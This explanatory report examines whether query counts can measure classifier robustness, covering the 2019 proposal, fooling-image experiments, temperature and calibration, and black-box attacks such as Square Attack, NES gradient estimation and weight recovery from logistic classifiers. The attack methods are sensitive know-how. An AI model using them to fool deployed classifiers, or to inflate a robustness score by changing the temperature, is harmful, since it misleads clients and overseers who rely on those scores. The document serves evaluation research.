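# Query counts as a measure of classifier robustness

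## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A query count measures how hard it is to push a classifier into a confident answer. A search program sends the classifier one input after another, choosing each based on the earlier replies, and the count is the number of inputs it sends before the classifier gives some chosen class a probability above a set level. In 2019 Canim, Kundu and Payne at IBM suggested that a company selling classification over the internet could publish a query count for every class its model recognises, and that customers could check the counts by running the search themselves. A high count is supposed to mean that the model is hard to fool.

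### Classifiers, queries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by kind of animal or emails into spam and non-spam. Many classifiers return a probability for each class. Such a classifier is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a vector $f(x) = (f_1(x), \dots, f_L(x))$, where $L$ is the number of classes and the entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest entry. For an image classifier, the input is a list of brightness values. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, and altering the picture means altering some of these values. Most of the evidence on query counts comes from image classifiers, but the definitions apply to any kind of input.

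A query is one input sent to the classifier plus its reply, the same unit as in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019). The reply may contain the whole vector of probabilities or only the predicted label. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the probabilities, from label-based attacks (NIST's term is "decision-based"), which use only the label.

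An adversary with black-box access sees only the model's replies. One with white-box access also sees the inside of the model, including its parameters, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 brightness values, how fast the probability of "cheetah" rises when that value goes up a little. It shows the adversary which way to change each value, which saves a great deal of searching. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats the two kinds of access as ends of one scale, measured by the number of permitted queries. An adversary with unlimited queries would eventually know the function exactly, which is as good as having the model itself.

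The adversary usually wants an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines this using a natural input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small perturbation limit $\epsilon$. An altered input $x'$ counts if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. The limit rests on the assumption that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class, so a changed answer must be an error. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a common choice of distance, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so at $\epsilon = 8$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 8. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) follows the usual practice of dividing adversarial examples by goal. An untargeted example only has to make the classifier wrong, while a targeted one has to make it predict a class that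 the adversary picked beforehand.

Carlini and colleagues also give the two standard ways of turning this into a robustness figure. One takes the worst loss (a number for how wrong the classifier is) that any permitted change can cause, averaged over natural inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the true class. The other takes the distance from each input to the nearest adversarial example and averages that. Both are usually intractable to compute exactly, so in practice people run attacks and report the worst they found. But what the two figures describe, at least on paper, is the lie of the land around an input: whether an error exists nearby, and how near. A query count describes the labour of getting to one. These can come apart. A classifier might have an error sitting right next to every photograph and still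 cost a clumsy search program a great many queries.

### Counting queries before 2019

Counting queries is older than the deep neural networks that most of this work now concerns. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, use the example of a spammer whose ideal sales message is blocked by a filter. The spammer wants the closest message that gets through, and can send test messages to learn whether the filter calls each one spam. Each change adds to the distance from the ideal message, and removing the product's name adds more than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters learnable, in this adversarial sense, if some algorithm always finds the closest message that passes, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter and the example messages.

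For linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a cutoff, they proved that when the features are continuous, the spammer can find a message whose cost is within any chosen margin of the lowest possible. When each feature is either present or absent, deciding whether a single feature matters to the filter at all is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Yet if every change has the same cost, the spammer can still efficiently find a message at no more than twice the lowest cost, without working out which features matter.

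Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended that last point to every classifier that splits the space of inputs into two parts, one of them convex (without dents or holes). They showed that the adversary again needs only polynomially many queries, for suitable costs, although reconstructing the whole boundary can need exponentially many. The method relies partly on binary search along a line from a blocked message to a passing one. Each query halves the stretch in which the boundary can lie, so narrowing a gap of width $G$ down to $\eta$ takes $\lceil \log_2 (G/\eta) \rceil$ queries. For example, ten queries narrow a gap of 1,000 units to less than one unit.

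Results like these are theorems about whole families of classifiers and about rates of growth, so they don't give a number for a particular product. The researchers who later built attacks on image classifiers did report query counts, but they used them to rate the attacks, with a lower count meaning a better attack. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark suite for the robustness of image classifiers, gives a short history of attacks that see only labels. An early one took on the order of a million queries for one image, later ones took tens of thousands and then thousands, and by 2021 two methods needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Canim, Kundu and Payne instead proposed keeping the attack fixed and using the query count to measure the classifier.

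### The supplier, the provider and the client

Their paper, *Uncheatable Machine Learning Inference* (titled *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* in one version), is a six-page work in progress. Most of it is about a different problem, and it includes no experiment on the robustness metric.

The setting has three parties. A supplier runs a classifier. A provider sells access to classification and claims to use the supplier's model. A client pays the provider and sees only the answers. Good models need a lot of computing power, so the provider has a motive to secretly substitute a worse model that needs less. Canim, Kundu and Payne ask how the client could detect this, and suggest statistical checks on performance, steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent-looking input), and a method they call instance seeding. They also sketch a blockchain-based auditor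 that would enforce the parties' service agreements.

The robustness metric addresses a second problem, which is that a client who reaches the right supplier may have no reason to trust its claims about quality. The model is hidden, so the client can only send inputs and read replies. Under the 2019 proposal, the supplier releases the design of an adversary model and a robustness score for each class. The client then runs the same adversary against the service and compares the results with the published scores. In 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, by South, Camuto and colleagues, still described users of closed commercial models as having to take developers' evaluation results at face value.

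### The metric

Canim, Kundu and Payne arrive at the metric through generative adversarial networks, in which two models are trained against each other. The generator produces fake data, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. Usually both models learn, but here the discriminator is frozen and serves as the classifier under test, so only the generator learns. If $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real, the generator is trained to maximize the average of $1 - D(x)$ over real data plus the average of $D(x)$ over the data it generates.

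With $D$ frozen, the generator cannot change the average over real data. Its only remaining task is to produce inputs to which $D$ gives a high probability. If "genuine" is read as "belongs to class $i$", this task is a search for inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to class $i$.

The proposed metric is the average number of queries the adversary model needs to bring the probability of class $i$ to a chosen threshold, starting from an image drawn uniformly from the space of all images. This is one point on the curve of class probability against number of queries. One could instead study the whole curve, and the proposal does mention the rate of convergence, but a single point gives a simpler figure.

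They give this in words. In symbols, let $x_0$ be the starting input and $x_t$ the input that the adversary sends as its $t$-th query. The first query sends the start unchanged, so $x_1 = x_0$, and from then on the adversary model picks each new input using the earlier inputs and replies. With a threshold $\tau$, the query count of one run is

$$T_i(x_0) = \min\{\, t \ge 1 : f_i(x_t) \ge \tau \,\}$$

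and the figure for the class is the mean over starting inputs,

$$N_i = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[\,T_i(x_0)\,\big].$$

In practice one estimates $N_i$ by making a number of runs from different random starts and averaging their counts.

In an invented example, the target is "cheetah" and $\tau = 0.9$. The program draws 3,072 random brightness values, which look like television static to a person, and the classifier gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.002. The program brightens a patch and keeps the change because the probability rises to 0.003. It then tries another patch and undoes that change because the probability falls. At query 412 the probability reaches 0.91, which is above $\tau$, so the run ends with a count of 412. The estimate for cheetahs is the average count over a hundred such runs, and the estimate for mice requires a separate hundred runs.

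The authors add that the published score might be a sigmoid of the average, an S-shaped function such as $1/(1 + e^{-k(N_i - m)})$ that maps any count into the range from 0 to 1. They don't specify the constants $k$ and $m$. The curve flattens for large counts, so very robust classes would all score about the same. The authors also say that the method could extend beyond images to any type of input.

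### Where the proposal is unclear

The authors call their procedure black-box, as it must be in this setting, because the client can only query the model. But in their worked illustration, the adversary uses the gradient of the model's outputs to decide how to alter the picture, which appears to require white-box access.

The two can be reconciled, because an adversary can estimate a gradient from replies alone, as in the zeroth-order methods that NIST lists among score-based attacks. It raises one brightness value slightly, then lowers it, and measures how the probability changes. The simplest version takes two queries for each value, or 6,144 queries for a single gradient of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, whereas a white-box adversary needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. The choice of reading could therefore change the count by a factor of thousands. It also matters who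 does the counting, because the supplier owns the model and can compute gradients directly. If the supplier gets the published figure that way, a client working from replies could not reproduce it, and the mismatch would not show whether the supplier was honest.

The illustration also doesn't match the definition in the text. It shows a targeted adversarial example for a classifier with two classes, cheetah and mouse. The adversary starts with a real photograph of a cheetah, which the classifier labels correctly, and adds a faint pattern. The classifier then labels the image a mouse with high probability, though anyone can see it is still a cheetah. The definition, however, starts from a uniformly drawn image, which is noise. Noise has no true class to preserve, and there is no original to stay close to, so a perturbation limit would have little purpose. The result is probably a fooling image,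 which means nothing to a person but which the classifier confidently assigns to some class. Experiments would be needed to show whether a classifier that resists adversarial examples also resists fooling images, or the reverse, and the paper doesn't address this question.

Even with both points settled, a supplier would still have to choose a threshold and an adversary before publishing $N_i$, because the proposal specifies neither. In its two-class example the probabilities add up to 1, so at $\tau = 0.5$ every possible starting input already meets the threshold for at least one class, and the run for that class ends after a single query. The history in *RoBIC* suggests that the choice of adversary matters a great deal, since query counts fell about a thousandfold between the early attacks and the later ones, mostly because the attacks improved.

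The definition also requires the service to return $f_i(x_t)$. If it returns only a label, the adversary cannot tell when it has reached the threshold, and someone has to redefine success, perhaps as the label switching to class $i$. Some runs may never succeed, so the tester must stop them at some query budget $B$, knowing only that their counts are larger than $B$. Leaving these runs out lowers the average and makes the attack look more efficient than it is, while counting them as $B$ makes the average depend on the chosen budget. Using the plain mean is also a choice, since a few very long runs can pull it far above the count of a typical run. A supplier with a thousand classes has a thousand of these means to publish or summarize further.

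## The starting input and the probability threshold

A query count depends on the input a run starts from and the condition that ends it. Researchers have used at least three stopping conditions and described all the resulting counts as measures of robustness, but a classifier can do well under one condition and badly under another.

### Three events that can end a run

Canim and colleagues proposed counting the queries a search needs to get from random noise to an input that the classifier assigns to class $i$ with at least a threshold probability. This report calls that number the noise-to-class count. It measures how hard it is to find any input that the classifier confidently assigns to the class, whether or not the classifier is right. If the target class is "cheetah" and the search program produces a recognizable image of a cheetah, the classifier's answer is correct and the search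 still ends. So even a perfect classifier has a finite count against an adversary that can produce recognizable images of the class.

Most attack research starts from a real input $x$ with true class $y$, keeps the altered version within the perturbation limit, and ends the run at the first error:

$$T_{\text{error}}(x, y) = \min\{\, t : \arg\max_j f_j(x_t) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{D}(x, x_t) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

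where $\arg\max_j f_j(x_t)$ is the predicted label. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, use this notion of success for text, with a distance measure that stands in for how noticeable the rewording is. This input-to-error count depends on how close the mistakes lie to real data, and on how good the adversary is at finding them. Since the ending involves no probability, the count also makes sense for a service that returns only labels. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, works in that setting, using an evolutionary search that looks for the boundary between classes while keeping the alteration small. To get a score for each class, a tester would need the targeted version. The score for "mouse" would then depend on which real inputs the tester started from, and rats would presumably give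 lower counts than cheetahs.

A run can also start from a real input and end when the probability of its true class falls below a chosen threshold, $f_y(x_t) < \tau$. This confidence-drop count measures how quickly an adversary can make a correct answer look doubtful. That matters if, for example, a company sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer and an adversary wants to overwhelm the reviewers. But the run may end while the label is still correct, as when the true class has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a low value for the true class guarantees a wrong label only if it is below $1/L$ with $L$ classes, or 0.1 with ten. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the confidence-drop and input-to-error events are the same, apart from exact ties, if both runs have the same perturbation limit.

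The counts could disagree for some classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to everything that doesn't resemble its training data. Runs from noise would take very many queries, perhaps the whole budget, even though a small change to any photograph might still cause an error. Or suppose that two classes lie far apart, with a single straight boundary midway between them. No small change to a photograph would cross the boundary, but noise far from it on either side could get a probability close to 1.

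### An evolutionary search from noise

The experiment closest to the noise-to-class count predates the proposal. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images for which a network gave a chosen class a high probability. They had hoped the images would be recognisable, but most were not, and these became known as "fooling images".

The two networks tested, LeNet and AlexNet, are now very old. LeNet was trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set and misclassified 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and ranked the wrong class first 42.6% of the time.

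The search kept an archive of the image with the highest probability so far for each class. At each step it picked an archived image at random, altered it at random, and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored a higher probability for any class than the archived image for that class, it replaced that image. The

 search used only the class probabilities, so it was a black-box, score-based search.

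Nguyen and colleagues' program generated images in two ways. With pixel-by-pixel encoding, it altered the values of individual pixels, starting from random ones. A digit has 784 of these values, and an ImageNet picture has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608. The other method used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Changing one weight in a CPPN changes the whole picture, and the pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. CPPN runs begin with very simple patterns, so only the pixel-by-pixel runs match the random start in the 2019 definition.

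| Network | Drawing method | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On digits, every pixel-by-pixel run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier assigned to each of the ten classes with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static. On ImageNet, the same method reached 99% confidence from AlexNet for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Switching to CPPNs quadrupled the median confidence with a quarter as many generations, though AlexNet had not changed. A tester who had tried only the pixel-by-pixel method might have concluded that AlexNet was quite hard to fool.

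Part of that apparent difficulty may come from a setting in the search program. Each of the 196,608 numbers initially had a 10% chance of changing, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. After 15,000 generations, a mutation would change 0.6 numbers on average. If the program followed this schedule to the end, most mutations in the last 5,000 generations changed nothing, and the search kept sending the network images it had already classified. Nguyen and colleagues did find high-confidence images when they used white-box access and followed the gradient. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, they reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

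Some of the CPPN images shared features with their class. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. A few, such as the bagel and the strawberry, looked like the real object to a person who knew the label. These images complicate the noise-to-class count because the final classification is arguably not an error.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many images the program evaluated in each generation, so the generations can't be converted directly into queries. The description of the published code, *Fooling Code*, gives only running times: about five minutes on a four-core machine for 200 generations on digits, and about four days on 128 cores for 5,000 generations on ImageNet. The ImageNet run therefore took roughly two and a half core-hours per generation, which suggests a great many evaluations but doesn't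 establish how many. If we assume 100 images per generation for illustration, 50 generations would take 5,000 queries and 20,000 generations would take two million. The network scored each ImageNet picture on ten different crops and averaged the results, so a client who had to send the crops separately would need twenty million queries for the 20,000 generations. These totals would cover all the classes at once, because any image could become the champion of any class, whereas the 2019 proposal needs separate runs for each class.

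### Retraining against the search

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding fooling images made with CPPNs to the training data as an extra class, training a new network, and running the search again. On digits they repeated this until they had fourteen retrained networks and fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Retraining didn't lower the median confidence for long. It dipped to 72.52% for one network and 76.13% for another, but each time it was back above 97% for the next network, and it was 99.15% for the last. The error rate on real digits stayed between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout. A supplier who happened to publish a score for one of the two low networks would have looked better than if they had tested the next network in the series.

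On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on the original photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retrained network was more robust against this adversary, but it had learned to detect the drawing style. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, a website where people had bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Under the 2019 proposal, the supplier publishes the adversary's design and could train against it. The query count would then rise, but pictures drawn in some other way might fool the classifier as well as before.

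Two further tests measured how much the images depended on a single network. When two copies of AlexNet differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved on one copy got the same label from the other, but only about 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. The label therefore carried over much more often than the high confidence did. When the search used the average of three different networks' probabilities, it still found images at 90% or above for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

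### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the problem comes from how such classifiers divide up the space of inputs. The network learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. A synthetic image can lie deep inside that region, far from any boundary and from any lion photograph. A model that also estimated how likely an input was to occur could discount such an image, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet.

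*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes one way a network can become confident about a meaningless input. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These networks divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each. The training data determine where the boundaries fall, and nothing creates more boundaries far beyond the data, so the outermost regions extend without limit. In one of these regions, the network's lead for a class after moving outwards by a distance $s$ has the form $a + bs$. If $b$ is positive, the lead keeps growing and the probability approaches 1, however little the input has to do with the class. Real images can move only a limited distance because brightness must stay between 0 and 255, and in networks with bounded internal values the lead levels off at a constant. The mechanism therefore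 makes confident predictions on meaningless inputs likely in some directions, but it doesn't determine how many queries an adversary needs to find such an input.

Newer searches suggest that a simple adversary can be enough to fool a classifier. *SPOOF* (2025) presents a black-box greedy hill climber that makes simple changes to pixels and keeps those that help. It produced high-confidence fooling images with almost no active pixels for several classifiers. Direct pixel changes had mostly failed on ImageNet in 2014, so that failure seems to have been due more to the search method than to the use of pixels.

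*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) finds something similar in CLIP and DINOv3, two models that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that software can match it with related content. They return similarity scores rather than class probabilities. In the ImageNet test with CLIP, the chosen content was the top match for 93.8% of the nearly blank images. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 75 cut that figure to 14.1%, and trimming them to their central 90% cut it to 4.7%. With DINOv3, JPEG compression cut it from 82.8% to zero. These tests compressed finished images, so they don't show that a service which compresses its inputs must have a high query count. An adversary querying that service would see replies to the compressed images and could adapt to them.

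One can also reach a similar result by starting from a real photograph. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters images until they are hard to recognise while the original classifier still gets 100% of them right. CLIP, used as a rough substitute for human viewers, identified only 24% of the most heavily altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 33% of those from ImageNet. Guessing would have scored 10%. None of the three counts would treat these images as successes for the adversary starting from a photograph, because the label never changes and the confidence stays high.

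There is also evidence pointing the other way. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) examines a model whose confidence in correct answers fell steadily as inputs got further from the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.85. This overall pattern is desirable. The two findings are compatible because the correlation describes inputs that people happened to collect, whereas a query count describes inputs that a program searched for. The program may need only a few high-confidence patches in a region where confidence is mostly low, and the correlation doesn't measure how many queries it takes to find one.

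### The threshold and the temperature

The threshold causes a different problem. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_L$ into probabilities:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/\theta}}$$

The number $\theta$ is the temperature, which is usually written $T$, but here $T$ is the query count. It is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal and a lower one makes them less equal, but dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which is largest. The classifier therefore gives each input the same label at every temperature.

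With two classes, only the margin $m$ between the target's logit and the other one matters, and the target's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-m/\theta})$. Setting this to at least $\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$m \ge \theta \ln\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ the logarithm is $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$, so the run ends once the margin reaches 2.197 times the temperature. Suppose that each query adds 0.02 to the margin, counting up from zero. At temperature 1 the run takes 110 queries. At temperature 4 the margin has to reach 8.789, which takes 440. The supplier has quadrupled its robustness score by changing one constant, and the classifier makes every decision as before. Higher thresholds stretch the counts further:

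| Threshold | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 queries | 110 queries | 440 queries |
| 0.99 | 58 queries | 230 queries | 920 queries |
| 0.9999 | 116 queries | 461 queries | 1,843 queries |

If no input gives a margin above 8, the highest probability at temperature 4 is about 0.88. No run would then reach the 0.9 threshold, and the class would look impossible to fool.

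A given threshold is also stricter for a service with more classes. If the other $L - 1$ classes have equal logits, the target's margin over them must reach $\theta\,[\ln(\tau/(1-\tau)) + \ln(L-1)]$. At temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.9, that is 2.197 with two classes and about 9.1 with a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues offered competition between similar classes as one reason for the low scores of dogs and cats in their ImageNet runs.

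Their results show how much the choice of threshold can matter on a real network. With pixel-by-pixel drawing, a threshold of 0.99 counts 45 of the 1,000 classes as fooled, while a threshold of 0.2 would count more than half. They also measured AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 86.7% for photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires higher confidence for a fooling image than AlexNet gave to most of the photographs it classified correctly.

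### Calibration

One remedy is to set the temperature by an outside standard before counting queries, and the obvious standard is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Raina and colleagues calibrate by choosing the temperature that gives the highest overall probability to the true labels of a set of inputs.

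A client can change the temperature from outside if the service returns the whole vector of probabilities with enough digits. Raising every probability to a power $\gamma$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect as changing the temperature from $\theta$ to $\theta/\gamma$. In the example above, a client using the service at temperature 4 could set $\gamma = 4$ and bring the query count back to 110. Choosing $\gamma$ needs only ordinary labelled inputs, which, as Raina and colleagues point out, would not look suspicious to a service that monitors for attacks.

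Experiments by Raina and colleagues show that temperature can distort published results as well as invented ones. They worked with text classifiers and measured accuracy under attack, not query counts. Their main example was DeBERTa, a language model trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative, which classified 88.96% of unaltered reviews correctly. Under Textfooler, an attack that replaces words, its accuracy fell to 17.82%. They then lowered the temperature until the model's average confidence rose from about 97% to 99.98%. Its prediction for every text stayed the same, yet its accuracy under Textfooler rose to 54.35%. When they calibrated the model, attacked the calibrated version, and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident one, accuracy fell back to 17.82%, so the earlier attack had failed to find altered texts that the overconfident model would misclassify.

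This can also happen unintentionally. DDi-AT, a training method meant to improve robustness, produced a model with 99.97% average confidence and 56.54% accuracy under Textfooler. A step that rescales gradients had made the model overconfident, and after calibration its accuracy under the attack was 18.36%, about the same as for ordinary training. Calibration didn't remove every improvement, however. Models that Raina and colleagues trained at a temperature of 200 still had 26.83% accuracy under the same attack after calibration, a modest gain over the 18.79% for the comparable model trained at the normal temperature.

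In the two-class example a high temperature raised the count, while in these experiments a low one gave the larger boost. The results differ because temperature has two effects. Raising it increases the margin that the threshold requires, and changing it also affects how much the adversary can learn from each reply. Suppose the true class leads by a margin of 3 and a trial change reduces the lead by 0.02. At temperature 1 the true class's probability falls by about 0.0009, which an adversary can easily detect. At temperature 0.1 it falls by about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is lost when a computer stores the probability in the usual single precision, so the adversary can't tell a useful change from a useless one. Very high temperatures flatten the replies too, and in the film-review tests they also made the model look somewhat more robust, though by much less than low temperatures did.

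Calibration matches confidence to accuracy on labelled inputs, which are real photographs or real reviews. It therefore provides little evidence about confidence on static, which matters particularly for the noise-to-class count. A calibrated classifier might still give 99% to a nearly empty image. Calibration usefully puts two suppliers' thresholds on a common scale, but it doesn't ensure that a classifier reporting 0.9 is right nine times out of ten on the inputs the adversary sends.

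### Ending the run when the label changes

The other remedy is to drop the probability threshold and end the run when the target becomes the top label. With two classes, this happens when the margin rises above zero, and the temperature has no effect because $0 \times \theta = 0$. Suppose the margin starts at −3 and again rises by 0.02 with each query. The label changes at query 151 at any temperature, whereas reaching a probability of 0.9 takes 260 queries at temperature 1 and 590 at temperature 4.

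Counting a changed label as success removes temperature from the success criterion, but temperature may still affect the search. Raina and colleagues already used this criterion, and their attacks failed anyway because the probabilities guiding them barely changed from one input to the next. The query count is independent of temperature only if the adversary's choices are too. A label-based attack like Duwe's meets this condition because it uses no probabilities. A hill climber that uses only whether the target's probability rose or fell also meets it when there are two classes and the service doesn't round its replies, since a larger margin means a higher probability at every temperature. With more classes this can fail, because temperature changes the relative weight of the other classes and so can change which of two images gives the target a higher probability.

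If a run starts from noise and ends when the target becomes the top label, the starting image already meets the condition for one class, as it does with two classes and a threshold of 0.5. If a classifier labels most static as "jellyfish", the average count for jellyfish will be close to 1. That count fits the definition but is little evidence of how the classifier handles anything else. The run can also end without a confident mistake, because with 1,000 classes the target can be the top label with a probability barely above 0.001. To measure what the 2019 proposal intended, a supplier would have to keep the probability threshold, apply it to calibrated probabilities, and publish the temperature along with the score.

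## How the adversary spends its queries

Even after the supplier has fixed the threshold and the temperature, the query count depends on the search program. Every program gets the same kind of reply, but some extract far more information from it than others. The programs below come from published work on evaluating image classifiers. Most start from a photograph and look for an error, though several would need only small changes to produce the noise-to-class count that Canim and colleagues proposed.

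### Sampling at random

The simplest adversary draws a fresh random input for every query and uses the reply only to check whether it has won. If a share $p$ of all inputs reaches the threshold, the chance that a run lasts exactly $t$ queries is $(1-p)^{t-1}p$, and the mean count is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{t \ge 1} t\,(1-p)^{t-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one input in a million reaches the threshold, the average run takes a million queries. But half of runs end within about 693,000 queries, and one in twenty takes more than three million.

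This count is unusually easy to interpret because it is the reciprocal of the share of inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the class. But it doesn't measure how quickly a more efficient program would find one of those inputs. A region that occupies a billionth of the input space can still be easy to reach for a program that can detect when it is getting closer.

### Keeping the changes that help

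A program can do much better by keeping its best input so far and altering that one. The evolutionary search that Nguyen and colleagues ran in 2014 worked this way. SimBA, a later attack, is a very simple version of this. It picks a random direction, such as making one value brighter, and tries a step along it. If that doesn't help, it tries the opposite step. Each attempt takes one or two queries.

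Changing one brightness value at a time is slow on a large picture, since a single value rarely affects the reply much. Square Attack changes a whole square patch at once. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it only tries the extremes: each value is either $\epsilon$ above the original or $\epsilon$ below it. To judge progress it uses the margin, which for an untargeted attack is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In outline:

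```
x' = x with every value moved by +ε or -ε             (1 query)
repeat until the classifier gets x' wrong, or the budget runs out:
    pick a square at random; squares shrink as the run goes on
    z = x' with each colour in the square reset,
        at random, to its original value +ε or -ε
    send z                                            (1 query)
    if z has a smaller margin than x', replace x' with z
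```

Each step uses one query, whether or not the program keeps the change. To get the noise-to-class count from the same program, a tester would start from noise, remove the limit $\epsilon$, let the colours in the square take any brightness, keep changes that raise $f_i$, and stop when $f_i$ reaches $\tau$.

The program here uses each reply only to check whether the change helped. It discards the size of the improvement, which it could have used to estimate how much further to go in that direction.

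### Estimating the gradient

Other attacks do use the size of the change. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates how the classifier's output responds to a single value $x_j$ by nudging it both ways:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x - h e_j)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step, $e_j$ is a picture with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $f$ is the score under attack. A complete gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture would take the 6,144 queries worked out earlier, so ZOO updates only some of the values at each step.

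NES (natural evolution strategy) nudges all the values together. It draws $m$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ from a normal distribution, tries each one forwards and backwards, and averages the directions according to how much they changed the output:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big[f(x + \sigma u_k) - f(x - \sigma u_k)\big]\,u_k$$

$\sigma$ sets the size of the nudges, and an estimate from $m$ directions takes $2m$ queries. With few directions, the estimate is poor. If the output changes linearly over such short distances, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{m/(m+d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 25 directions, or 50 queries, the cosine is about 0.09 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 0.013 for an ImageNet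 picture 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values.

A short step along the CIFAR-10 estimate makes 9% of the progress that the same step along the true gradient would make, but it uses less than 1% of the 6,144 queries that the true gradient requires. The estimate therefore yields about eleven times as much progress per query. The program also moves a good deal in directions perpendicular to the true gradient, which matters when it has to keep the image close to a photograph.

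Later attacks are designed to get more information from each reply. Bandits carries information from one gradient estimate to the next. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient entry, which is enough for an attack that changes every input value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It flips the signs in groups and keeps the flips that help.

### A classifier that gives itself away

With some classifiers, an adversary can stop estimating and simply solve for the answer. A logistic classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

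$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w \cdot x + b.$$

If the service returns exact probabilities, the adversary can apply the logarithm on the right to each reply and recover the sum. It sends a starting picture, then $d$ copies of it, each with a different one of its $d$ values changed by $h$. It subtracts the first sum from each of the others and divides by $h$ to get the weights, then uses the first sum to find $b$. After $d + 1$ queries the adversary knows the whole model and can work out the best possible picture without sending any more. It sets every value with a positive weight to its maximum and every other value to its minimum, which gives a picture that reaches the threshold if any picture can.

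A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the adversary learns the model with 3,073 queries and wins with the next one, for a count of 3,074. An adversary that already knows the weights needs 1 query, or 2 if the rules require it to send the unaltered starting picture first. Neither count depends on the distance to the threshold, provided that none of the probing pictures happens to reach it. A supplier could therefore raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9999 without changing either count.

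Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same size and differ only in sign. The sums for random noise then follow a bell curve, and one can measure the threshold's distance above their average in standard deviations. The hill climber in the table starts from average noise and sets one value at a time to its maximum, trying the minimum if that doesn't help.

| Adversary | Threshold 4 standard deviations up | 6 up | 80 up |
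|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 32,000 queries | about a billion | beyond any budget |
| Hill climber | about 190 | about 290 | about 3,800 |
| Solving for the weights | 3,074 | 3,074 | 3,074 |
| Weights already known | 1 | 1 | 1 |

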